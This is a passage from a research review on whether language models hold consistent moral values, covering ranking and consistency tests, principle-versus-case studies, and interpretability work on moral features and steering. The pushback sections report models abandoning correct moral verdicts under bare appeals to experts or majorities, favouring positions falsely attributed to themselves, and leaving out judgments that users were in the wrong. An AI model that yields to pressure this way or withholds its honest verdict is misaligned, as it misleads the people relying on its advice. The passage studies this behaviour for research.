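For honesty, loyalty and fairness, the left side is 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* applied both tests to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4. The models read pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and chose the worse act. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as physical care, fairness or loyalty, and the seven principles form 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of acts, from severe to mild, and presented every pair in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of choices. They could read the probability that each model gave to "1" or "2" as its next word, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

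A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets. The model followed that ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight of them, six of which came from GPT-5.2. A mix of rankings fitted 13 sets. The study concludes that most sets had weak or unstable rankings.

Still, the observed 60% is far higher than chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick the worse act in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them are transitive, so a model that chose at random would fit a ranking in 0.24% of sets. The models' choices clearly have some order. The 90% standard is also demanding, since a thoughtful person might find two of the seven acts about equally bad.

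Presenting the two acts in the opposite order is a better test of whether a model's ranking reflects moral judgment. In 26 of 30 comparisons, this changed the ranking or whether the choices fitted any ranking. But reversing the choice in a single pair is enough to change a ranking. If choices reversed independently, a reversal rate of about one pair in eleven would produce the same result, so many of the changes may be swaps between acts that the model treated as similarly bad. Some changes were much larger. In one group, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven acts, then as the second least bad when each pair appeared in the opposite order.

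Each group contained only one act per principle, so a ranking of the acts isn't necessarily a ranking of values. Human raters had judged the physical-care violations more severe than the loyalty violations in every group, so a model might be ranking severity instead of values. Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, but sanctity appeared at both the top and the bottom. The study leaves open whether this variation is a fault, because a model may reasonably weigh a principle differently when the acts change.

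Averaging made the models look much more consistent. When the researchers combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests and gave almost the same ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. Most people in an earlier experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues also ranked those two first and last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's individual sets. Someone who saw only the averages could conclude that these models share a stable, human-like moral hierarchy.

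Regenwetter and colleagues found that people's moral choices were transitive, but this doesn't establish that models are less consistent than people. Researchers have to estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated answers, and their tests normally allow for sampling error. The models' probabilities were exact, so a preference of 51% in the wrong direction could make a model fail. The study of models also tested all five without reasoning, and reasoning might have changed their choices.

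An older study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025), tested whether models' answers fit a stable preference of any kind, using a standard from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, if someone chooses one option when another is available, their other choices shouldn't imply that they prefer the second. People's choices meet this standard if and only if they could have come from maximising some fixed measure of value.

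Seror asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether one may withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose from a list of 100 combinations of answers, with each answer on a scale from 0 to 5. Because the lists often left out the answers a model would have liked best, Seror compared each model's consistency with that of sets of random choices from the same lists. Only seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of the random sets. About two would have passed by chance, so some of the seven probably had fairly stable preferences.

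Those preferences may have had little to do with ethics. For the seven models that passed, the estimated ideal answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the combination nearest the middle would be very consistent without having a view on the questions. One of the seven was a version of Llama 3.2 with only a billion parameters, so passing evidently doesn't require sophisticated moral reasoning.

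### When the stakes rise

Libert and colleagues tested a simpler kind of consistency. If only the potential harm in a case grows, a model may change its verdict once, but it shouldn't switch back. In one of their simulated jobs, a support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. The price rises over five levels, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension.

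Apart from a correction for noise, their monotonicity score is the net change in the model's rate of recommending the upgrade divided by the total movement in that rate. If the rates are 90%, 70%, 40%, 20% and 30%, the net change is 60 percentage points and the total movement is 80, so the score is 0.75. A rate that only falls or only rises scores 1.

Most models did well, with 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scoring at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, which looks like a reasonable response to the harm. GPT-5.4's rate fell until the fourth level but rose at the fifth, where the sale would hurt the customer most.

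But a model whose answers don't depend on the price also gets a perfect score, because its rate never reverses. The score uses rates averaged over five paraphrases, and paraphrases at the same level could differ by up to 99 percentage points. The average can therefore change in an orderly way even when the rates for individual paraphrases don't, just as averaging produced tidy rankings in the study of values.

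### From principles to cases

A model could rank values consistently in the abstract and still ignore them in practice. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 for this by comparing their answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers general principles, with their judgments of short vignettes about particular acts.

According to *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), the questionnaire has 30 items. In one, respondents rate how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to a moral decision. One care vignette quoted in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* describes a teenage boy chuckling at an amputee on the subway. Someone who rates emotional suffering as highly relevant should usually judge the boy harshly.

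MINT Lab reports that both models answered consistently within each test, but their questionnaire scores explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their vignette judgments. For people, the figure was 17% to 38%, so their principles predicted their judgments better than the models' did, but still fairly poorly.

The comparison may be unfair to the models. People differ widely in how much they care about loyalty, for example, but repeated runs of the same model may barely differ, which would leave little variation for questionnaire scores to explain. If a model always rated loyalty at 3 and judged disloyal acts accordingly, its scores would explain almost none of the small random variation left in its judgments, even though those judgments followed its principles. A fairer test would change how much a model values loyalty, by instruction or training, and see whether its judgments of disloyal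 acts change too. Both models also date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Seror also found that when models answered the five questions directly, they tended to express less support for using personal data without consent, restricting individual autonomy and letting machines make moral decisions than their constrained choices implied. The models may express more caution than they apply. But the implied views were calculated with a formula that assumes each model has stable preferences, and most of the models did not pass the test for stable preferences.

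Other work suggests that some priorities hold across different cases. MINT Lab describes a 2024 study in which Yuan and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas where both options were defensible. The models chose truth over loyalty 93.48% of the time, and their preferences held even when the dilemma specified bad consequences. Such a consistent preference is better evidence of a commitment than an answer to a questionnaire. Yet the best models gave the same answer to different formulations of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time, so part of the preference may depend on how the researchers worded the options.

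### Different reasons in different cases

In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave five open models six longer dilemmas and asked them to choose among three actions and explain why. Each model answered each dilemma ten times, which produced 300 explanations. One annotator sorted these into seven types of reasoning, including utilitarian, duty-based, care-based and virtue-based. The main type changed from case to case. Hota and Jokinen conclude that the models lack a unified moral worldview and shift their reasoning with the scenario's framing and vocabulary.

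The differences between the cases provide a simpler explanation. In one, an engineer can save more than 50 people on a collapsing bridge by cutting power to a hospital, which puts three to five patients at risk. All the models tended to give utilitarian reasons in this case. In another, a manager discovers that a kind and long-serving candidate for promotion made a costly mistake, which her team concealed out of loyalty. The models most often appealed to character in this case. Nearly anyone would talk about the number of lives in the first case and about honesty or loyalty in the second. A model that gave the same kind of reason in both would show the insensitivity that critics of moral register complain about.

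A model committed to a moral consideration should give it similar weight wherever it applies, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it. Testing this requires two cases that raise the same consideration. The promotion case could be paired with another dilemma in Hota and Jokinen's collection, in which a bridesmaid learns through her work that the groom is an embezzler. Both involve deciding whether to reveal a damaging truth about someone. If a model would tell the bride because people deserve the truth, but would hide the candidate's mistake, it should be able to identify a relevant difference. It would show good judgment by pointing out that the bride is about to make a decision she may regret for life, while the candidate's mistake is a year old. If the model cited only loyalty in the promotion case, it would need to explain why the bridesmaid's duty of confidentiality to her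 employer matters less.

The coding may also have created some of the shifts. Two of the published example explanations say that the bridesmaid should tell the bride, for the sake of their friendship and the bride's wellbeing. The annotator coded one as virtue ethics and the other as care ethics. The annotator also coded two explanations that object to a biased algorithm as unfair differently, one as duty and the other as justice. With only one annotator, the study cannot measure how often the same reason would get two different labels. The answer options also suggested some of the reasons, since the option to reveal the candidate's mistake included the words "fairness matters".

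The study didn't include people, so it can't show whether models change their reasoning more than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) does have a human comparison. In that study, several models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. According to a Penn State article by Fetzer (2026), also titled *Who gets the kidney?*, the patients differed in traits such as age, number of dependents, health and drinking habits. Hundreds of people without specified medical training had already judged the same cases in earlier studies.

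Hosseini told Fetzer that the models often relied on a single trait, such as drinking, while people balanced several. This would be a poor way to allocate kidneys, but it isn't inconsistent. A model that always preferred the patient who drinks less, and considered age only to break ties, would make transitive choices and have a very stable commitment. Consistency tests can't detect that such a commitment is too crude.

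The human figures may also exaggerate how well individuals balance the traits. If one participant cares only about age, another only about dependents and a third only about drinking, their pooled choices will look balanced even though each participant considered only one trait. Comparing a model with individual participants would avoid this problem.

Models also rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option, whereas people often expressed indecision. Hosseini suggests that people may want to avoid responsibility for the choice, but flipping a coin can also express the view that both patients have an equal claim. A model that never flips the coin either ranks one patient clearly above the other in almost every pair or tends to give definite answers. Dickerson and colleagues found that further training on a small number of examples often brought the models' choices and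 their use of the coin flip closer to people's, so the models' original priorities were evidently easy to change.

### Defending a verdict

Philosophers often test a moral view by objecting to it. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) automated this test for nine models, using 200 of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous dilemmas. The models didn't have to choose from fixed answers, so they could give conditional verdicts.

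After a model gave its verdict and reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the type of argument the model had used, from a catalogue by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues. Each type has standard critical questions. For example, if a model argues that an action serves an important value, one question is whether another action would serve it with fewer drawbacks. Claude adapted the questions to the case, and the model answered them. Claude and GPT-5.4 then scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the verdict, and whether the model had held a stable position.

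The judges agreed on whether any part had failed outright in 89.6% of the defences. Only 18.2% had a failure, so if each judge flagged about that many, kappa is roughly 0.65, which is decent but leaves some room for the judges' preferences to affect their verdicts. People reviewed the disagreements.

Seven of the nine models had failures in fewer than 13% of their defences, including GPT-5.4 at only 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 had failures in about half. Most failures came from giving too little support, and irrelevant answers were very rare. Claude judged its own answers, but GPT-5.4 failed them on overall sufficiency at about the same rate, so excessive self-criticism probably doesn't explain Claude's low score. However, GPT-5.4 also judged its own answers, and it received the highest score.

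Models contradicted themselves or dropped their original argument in only 2.1% of the defences. They more often weakened their claims. The defences with the weakest support used words such as "might" about ten times in a typical defence of 750 words, compared with six or seven times in the others.

Whether this is a fault depends on the objection. Suppose a model says that a doctor must keep a patient's secret, and is then asked about the danger to the patient's wife. The model could make its view more accurate by replying that the duty holds unless someone else is at serious risk, or it could avoid the question by replying that the answer might depend on many factors. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring registers only that a claim has become narrower, not whether the change was justified. Claude's low score could therefore come partly from a willingness to accept good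 objections.

Henselmans and colleagues argue that their results count against a strong version of the facsimile hypothesis, on which a model that only reproduces moral language should be unable to defend its argument once someone questions the steps. But philosophical texts also contain objections and replies, so a model could have learned to reproduce those too. A model might also defend a position without holding it, as a good lawyer can. One check would be to ask the model to defend the opposite verdict. If it did equally well, the quality of its defence would be weak evidence of its own commitments.

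A comparison with Libert and colleagues' study, which tested the same nine models, gives another reason for doubt. GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best but had the lowest average score for coherent behaviour in the simulated jobs (0.53).

The arguments also changed between the reasoning models wrote before the verdict and the justification they gave with it. In the eight models whose reasoning the judges could read, the type of argument differed in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%, and Samway and colleagues found a change in the same direction in trolley problems. Since only Claude classified the arguments, and many moral arguments fit more than one type, some of the difference is probably noise. The rise in arguments from consequences is harder to attribute to noise, because random errors would be about as likely to reduce it.

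### Pushback

In ordinary use, objections come from users, who may offer a good argument, a bad one or none at all. A model with a moral commitment can change its verdict when an objection raises a relevant fact or exposes a flaw in its reasoning, but it shouldn't do so just because the user is unhappy.

Suppose a model has advised someone to tell a friend that her novel isn't ready for publishers. The user then replies in one of these ways:

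| The user's reply | A model that responds to reasons | A model that responds to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| "I really think you're wrong." | Keeps its verdict | Changes it |
| "You're wrong, because the book has already gone to the printer." | May change it | Changes it |
| "I agree with you. By the way, the book has already gone to the printer." | May change it | Keeps it |
| A bad argument, repeated angrily | Keeps its verdict | Changes it |

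Researchers can't tell the two models apart with the second reply, which is probably the most natural, because it combines a reason with pressure. They can do so by putting the new fact in the original description of the case, where nobody is pushing for either answer. If the fact changes the verdict there too, the model was probably responding to the fact.

A test of whether a model keeps its moral judgment under objections needs an initial verdict, because without one researchers can't easily tell whether the model yielded or was uncertain. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) makes this point to explain why it asks for a model's judgment before introducing disagreement. By contrast, van Nuenen and Sachdeva added persuasion cues to the Reddit posts themselves, so the cues were part of the story from the beginning.

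In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) put pressure on nine models by telling them that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without saying why. The moral questions came from the ETHICS collection and the factual ones from two standard tests. They then divided the rate at which models corrected a wrong answer under helpful pressure by the rate at which models abandoned a correct one under misleading pressure. A ratio above 1 means that models respond more to pressure towards the correct answer.

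The average ratio was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

The models' low initial accuracy can explain the moral result. Before any pressure, they matched the correct moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would produce. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the official ones, it has no basis for distinguishing pressure towards them from pressure away from them, and the ratio will be close to 1. The accuracy is also suspiciously low. Machidon and colleagues found that newer models matched the majority of human annotators on 88% or 89% of items from the same collection. GPT-4o is older, but a score of only 48.6% is hard to believe. The researchers may have introduced an error when they converted the items into two-option questions.

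The average factual ratio is also less reliable than it appears, because a few models with very high ratios raised it. Three of the nine models had factual ratios below 1, and dividing one average rate by the other, instead of averaging the models' ratios, gives 1.26.

The study shows that a bare appeal to experts or the majority can change models' moral verdicts. The strongest misleading appeals changed between 10% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 68% (GPT-4o mini) of a model's verdicts. Not all of these changes are improper, since the views of informed experts can be some evidence even in ethics. But the appeals included no arguments, and models with firm views on these mostly simple cases should seldom have changed their verdicts. Telling the models to judge independently of any consensus reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 37% to 16%.

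Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised the rate at which it yielded from 13% to 34%. The researchers also classified 500 chains of thought in which models had yielded. In about 82% of the moral ones, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, while in 16% the model reasoned its way to the official answer and then gave the other one. The low baseline accuracy makes these labels uncertain too. If they are roughly right, a reader usually couldn't tell from the explanation alone that the model had yielded, because the reasons would support the new verdict.

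### Distance, ownership and numbers

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) studied when models yield to views supported by arguments. They gave 78 dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model placed its judgment on a seven-point scale between two options, then read an argument for a position on the other side.

When an argument recommended a position one or two points from their own, models closed about 30% to 50% of the gap, but they closed only 7% to 24% when it was four or more points away. Weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain this, because the pattern remained after accounting for how persuasive each argument was rated. The models therefore didn't simply agree with whatever they read. But, as Wang and Koch recognise, resisting distant views isn't the same as responding to reasons, since a distant view may have the best argument.

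In another experiment, researchers told models that a position the models hadn't favoured came from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o then preferred that position to its original one 91% of the time when told it was its own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. The content was the same in each case, so a fixed weighing of the moral considerations can't explain the differences. Newer models were much less susceptible. GPT-5.4 adopted the position only 12% of the time when told it was its own.

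Wang and Koch then gave the models an argument for their original view. Most models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. Wang and Koch compare this to people's tendency to defend positions they have committed to. But the models had already switched views once in these cases, so their original preferences may have been weak. The result is still a reason for caution about tests like Henselmans and colleagues', because a model may keep favouring a view that it holds only because someone attributed that view to it.

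The last experiment placed a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. The two weaker models lost confidence steadily as more copies opposed them. The five stronger models, on average, held their position when two copies opposed them and one agreed, and three of these models became less confident only when all three copies disagreed. When all three copies opposed them, the stronger models ended with less than 50% confidence in their original answer in 41.5% of trials, and the weaker models did in 91.5%.

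Wang and Koch see a parallel with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often conformed to a unanimous group but resisted when they had a single ally. They didn't test people on the same dilemmas, so they can't say whether models conform more than people do. Their design also gives each opponent an argument, so a model facing three opponents reads three opposing arguments and could reasonably change its mind. To isolate the effect of the number of opponents, one opponent could present all three arguments, or three opponents could repeat the same one.

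A model can also seem to give in without changing its verdict. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of people in personal conflicts with their replies to those same people. When a model had judged a user to be in the wrong, its reply often left this out. The model may have changed its judgment, or kept it and avoided stating it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking for a direct verdict immediately after the reply. If the verdict was still that the user was wrong, the problem would be a lack of candour rather than an unstable view of the case.

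## Evidence from inside the models

A model might complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" for several reasons. It may weigh the theft against the child's life, or it may approve of almost anything that helps a child. The word "morally" may also prompt a style of writing in which sympathetic cases end with "justified". A model with enough overlapping word patterns could pass any test that rewords the prompt, so researchers have to study how the model produces its answer to tell these explanations apart.

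Researchers can examine the internal computations of open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical weights. Such a model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier words into the hidden states of later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the last word's final hidden state. Researchers can record any of these numbers, or change some and see whether the answer changes.

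### Reading and changing a model's activity

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state. If a probe can separate moral prompts from neutral ones, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes them, but the model may not use that information for its verdicts. The classifier that separated moral from neutral content at OLMo-2's earliest layer was a probe, so it had this limitation.

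A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Features are often easier to interpret than the individual numbers in a hidden state, because one may respond mainly to descriptions of suffering and another to legal language. Observing a feature shows the kinds of text in which it is active but, like using a probe, doesn't show what the model does with the information.

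To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal activity. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts, such as "Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child", then copy one component's output from the first run into the second and measure how much the verdict changes. They can also replace a component's output with its average to measure how much the model depends on it. Steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden state. If this changes the answer, the direction can influence the model, though the model may not normally rely on it.

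### Moral content, judgment or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) provides the most direct test of what moral components respond to. The study covers seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests).

The researchers first looked for moral attention heads using 73 pairs of phrases that ended in "is morally". They compared these with 32 control pairs that described subjects such as the weather and ended in a neutral phrase like "is typically". In each model, they selected the ten heads whose effects differed most between the two sets.

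In this comparison, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the descriptive controls, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large. When Liga and colleagues instead compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, using the same ending and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03. Most of the difference therefore came from something unusual about the descriptive controls rather than from moral content.

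For the main test, they wrote new pairs and had five people rate them without knowing the intended categories. They kept 227:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child.
- 107 pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party.
- 40 descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

The researchers gave the models each pair twice, once ending in "is morally" and once in just "is". Before each version they put two example sentences, about a sunny day being good and a flat tyre being bad, so that the models would complete both versions with a judgment. They scored each answer by adding the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "right", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones.

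They then measured each head's share of the total effect on a pair. If *e*ₕ is the change in score from copying head *h*, then

share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / (sum of |*e*| over all heads)

A head that moves the score by 0.03, when the effects of all the heads add up to 0.60, has a share of 5%. The possible explanations for the ten selected heads predict different shares:

| If the heads respond to | Their share should be |
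|---|---|
| Moral content | Larger on moral pairs than on pairs about other norms, with or without "morally" |
| Judgments by any norm | Similar on moral pairs and pairs about other norms, and larger than on descriptive pairs |
| The word "morally" | Large on every kind of pair with the word, and small without it |

The results fit the second row best:

| Result for the ten heads | With "morally" | Without it |
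|---|---|---|
| Share on moral pairs divided by share on other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share on other norms divided by share on descriptive pairs | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Preference lost on moral pairs when the heads are removed | 23% | 18% |
| Preference lost on other norms when the heads are removed | 28% | 21% |

The preference is how much better the model scores a word like "comforting" than one like "mocking". Without "morally", the ten heads still accounted for four to five times as much of the preference as ten random heads, so they weren't simply responding to that word. On 400 short scenarios from the ETHICS collection, which the researchers hadn't written, removing the ten heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

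"Judgments by any norm" is still too narrow a description, because the heads seem to help the model judge what is good or bad more generally. Liga and colleagues tested 58 more pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody's conduct is at issue. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence or manners.

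This is evidence against the idea that moral verdicts come from a separate set of associations with moral vocabulary. A model could still have moral commitments by using general mechanisms to give honesty a stable weight. Psychologists still disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment.

But the general machinery could itself rely on loaded words. "Comforting" has better associations than "mocking", and "winning" than "losing", so a model could get many pairs right from the changed word alone. The ten heads do attend to the changed words more than average. Word associations aren't enough for some pairs, though. "Trusting" usually sounds positive, but trusting a surprising statistic before citing it is worse than verifying it. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that their main pairs don't separate the norm at stake from the topic and wording. Their experiment controls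 well for the word "morally" but much less well for the other words in a case.

The heads may also help produce evaluative words rather than the underlying judgment. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the heads still reduced the preference for the better option on moral pairs by a median of 24%. But this effect was larger than that of removing any random set of heads in only six of the 14 models. This exception is important because answer format affects verdicts so much.

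### Features that follow a word

The sparse autoencoder features gave a different result. Most of those that had looked moral were responding to "morally" itself.

Liga and colleagues used 14 feature dictionaries from seven of the models. In one dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B, they found 91 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. The features' average activity on moral prompts was 0.150, but it fell to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end. On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was the last word. By this measure, "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" looks like a moral prompt, although it hardly makes sense.

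The new pairs confirmed the pattern in all 14 dictionaries. When prompts ended in "morally", the descriptive pairs activated these features 70% to 99% as much as the moral pairs did. Without the word, even the moral pairs barely activated them. "Ethically" activated them at about four-fifths of the usual level and "socially" at about half. "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence had almost no effect, so the features depended on the word's position as well as its meaning.

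These are clear examples of lexical patterns inside a model, but the absence of better moral features is less informative because the dictionaries captured very little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair. On the original pairs, the median *R*² was 0.04, where 1 would mean that a dictionary captured the whole difference. The model could easily have had a feature that responded to the moral content but was missing from the dictionary.

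Other tests showed that the models represent what kind of norm is at stake. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", each model's answer matched the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier could also identify the category from the output of the ten selected heads with 83% accuracy, even though those heads had similar shares across categories. It did just as well with ten random heads, so its accuracy doesn't show that the selected heads specialise in moral judgment.

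The models' internal representation of moral words has a small effect on their verdicts. Liga and colleagues removed or altered the direction associated with moral words in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. On moral pairs, the models then usually favoured the better version less strongly, by between 2% and 11%. All but one of these models showed a smaller drop on the other kinds of pair, so the effect was largely specific to moral cases.

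The best control for vocabulary was a set of 23 "twins", pairs of cases in which only the person at risk changes. One case is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin is about not fastening your own. The models judged the harm to others more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and their verdicts showed no clear difference in the other 17. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin 90% of the time. The models therefore seem to respond to a morally relevant fact when nearly all the words stay the same, although the word "child" has moral associations of its own.

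### Where moral categories appear

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested finer distinctions in larger models. They looked for five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence vignettes, such as someone laughing at a stranger who has dropped their groceries. They averaged the model's hidden states over these vignettes and subtracted the average for vignettes about breaches of social convention:

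**v** = mean hidden state for the foundation − mean hidden state for conventions

The resulting direction should point towards care, for example, and away from mere rudeness or oddity. To test it, the researchers measured how far the hidden states for Reddit posts lay along that direction. People had already labelled the posts by moral foundation, and the researchers had not used any of these posts to build the directions.

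Posts about a moral foundation scored higher than comparison posts in all 35 combinations of foundation and base model (a model before instruction tuning). This suggests that the distinctions come from pretraining, not from later training in how an assistant should talk. Instruction tuning then sharpened them in some models and weakened them in others. It strengthened the distinction for care in the smaller Llama model but weakened the distinctions for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B.

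The separation was modest, however. Authority was the foundation with the clearest separation, and its median AUC was 0.61. This means a randomly chosen post about authority would score higher than a randomly chosen comparison post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is probably slightly too high, because Yu and colleagues report each result at the layer where the separation was greatest.

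The five moral foundations are described as distinct dimensions, but loyalty and authority almost coincided in all 14 models. In 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory traditionally groups fairness and care together. The models evidently make some moral distinctions, but they don't separate all five foundations equally clearly.

These categories also appear in different layers depending on the model, so there is no single layer to examine across models. In two Llama models with 32 layers, individual features matched the directions best around layers 15 to 19. The match was strongest in early and late layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and near the end in Qwen3-30B.

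Some of the features look more like topics than moral considerations. GPT-5.1 named the features based on the texts that activated them most, and experts in moral foundations theory corrected about 8% of its interpretations. Yet one feature listed under authority responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles, such as "assistant professor", and one listed under fairness concerns the quality of evidence in studies. These may be useful descriptions of what the features detect, but neither feature is obviously about whether an act is right.

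Yu and colleagues ran several controls against superficial cues. The vignettes had the same format and similar lengths, and sentiment analysis showed no general tendency for the moral ones to be more negative than the conventional ones. The comparison with social conventions also rules out features that respond to any breach of a rule. But these checks don't control for words tied to a topic. Stories about cruelty will mention mocking and insults more often than stories about etiquette, and both the vignettes and the Reddit posts may contain such words.

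### Steering a model's moral answers

Steering along these directions changed how the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell almost linearly with the strength of the steering. This is much better evidence that the directions influence the models' answers than a probe could provide.

The effects weren't large. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 1.42, so the strongest push in the main experiment (20% of the hidden state's usual size) would raise a rating by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The same push would raise a rating by about 0.52 points for the instruction-tuned Mistral model and by less than 0.03 for its base version. Yu and colleagues again report results from the layer with the strongest usable response, which makes the effect look larger than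 it would at a layer chosen in advance.

A direction could also raise the care score by making a model agree more with everything. This is plausible because Liga and colleagues found that a single direction made all 14 of their models judge moral acts, manners and descriptive phrases more favourably. When they added a direction that distinguished moral phrases from phrases about other norms, the models became more likely to call a matter moral but judged every kind of phrase less favourably.

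Yu and colleagues ran a better check using a second questionnaire, about general values, whose scoring corrects for a tendency to give high or low ratings. They pushed each model away from authority and towards care. If the direction has a broader moral meaning, benevolence scores should rise and conformity scores should fall. Scores changed as predicted in 64 of 84 cases (76%), compared with about half expected by chance. But the 84 cases include combined scores that partly repeat others, and the base Mistral model moved the wrong way on every measure. The directions therefore have some meaning beyond the first questionnaire, but not reliably in every model.

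GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's questionnaire answers barely predicted their judgments of particular acts, so even a reliable change in questionnaire scores may not change a model's advice to someone with a real dilemma.

### How the reasons change from step to step

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, come closest to studying explanations. Their main experiment used 1,200 scenarios and three models: GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In four written steps, the models identified the moral issue, considered intentions and context, looked at the issue from several perspectives, and reached a judgment.

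Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step. The frameworks included duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers treated the highest-scoring framework as dominant and calculated a drift rate:

drift rate = number of changes in the dominant framework / 3

If a model appeals to duty, then character, then consequences twice, its drift rate is 2/3, because the framework changes in two of the three transitions. The average drift rate was between 55.4% and 57.7% for the three models, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of the reasoning sequences kept the same dominant framework throughout.

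Switching between frameworks is weaker evidence against stable reasons than it may seem, because a small change in emphasis could count as a switch. The dominant framework had a median score of 35 out of 100 and received more than half the points in only 8.1% of steps. The four instructions also raise different considerations, since intentions lead naturally to questions of character, and other people's perspectives to questions of harm. All three models became most utilitarian at the third step, and Huang and colleagues recognise that the phrase "multiple perspectives" may have contributed to this.

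In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models reasoning step by step were 60.8% accurate when they could choose their frameworks and 53.4% accurate when they had to keep to one. As with Hota and Jokinen's dilemmas, a change in the type of reason a model gives doesn't show that the weight it gives to any consideration is unstable.

The study's measure of whether the switches were justified shows the danger of using one model to label another's reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B gave Llama's reasoning an average score of 0.191 out of 1. But the 17.7% of sequences without a switch automatically scored 1, which accounts for almost the whole average. The sequences with switches must have averaged only about 0.02, yet human annotators endorsed 94.4% of the switches they judged. With a disagreement that large, the low scores are better evidence about the LLM judge than about Llama's reasoning.

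### What the probes and interventions found

Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama and Qwen to predict the mix of frameworks from the hidden state at the end of each step. They measured the error by KL divergence, where *y* is the share of points that a framework received and *ŷ* is the probe's prediction:

KL = Σ *y* log(*y* / *ŷ*)

A score of 0 means a perfect prediction. The best Llama probe was at layer 63 of 81, with a score of 0.123, and the best Qwen probe was at layer 17 of 81, with 0.137. These scores were 16.8% to 22.2% lower than those of a baseline that predicted the usual mix for each step. But probes at 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's were nearly as good, so the results don't identify a particular place where the models represent ethical frameworks.

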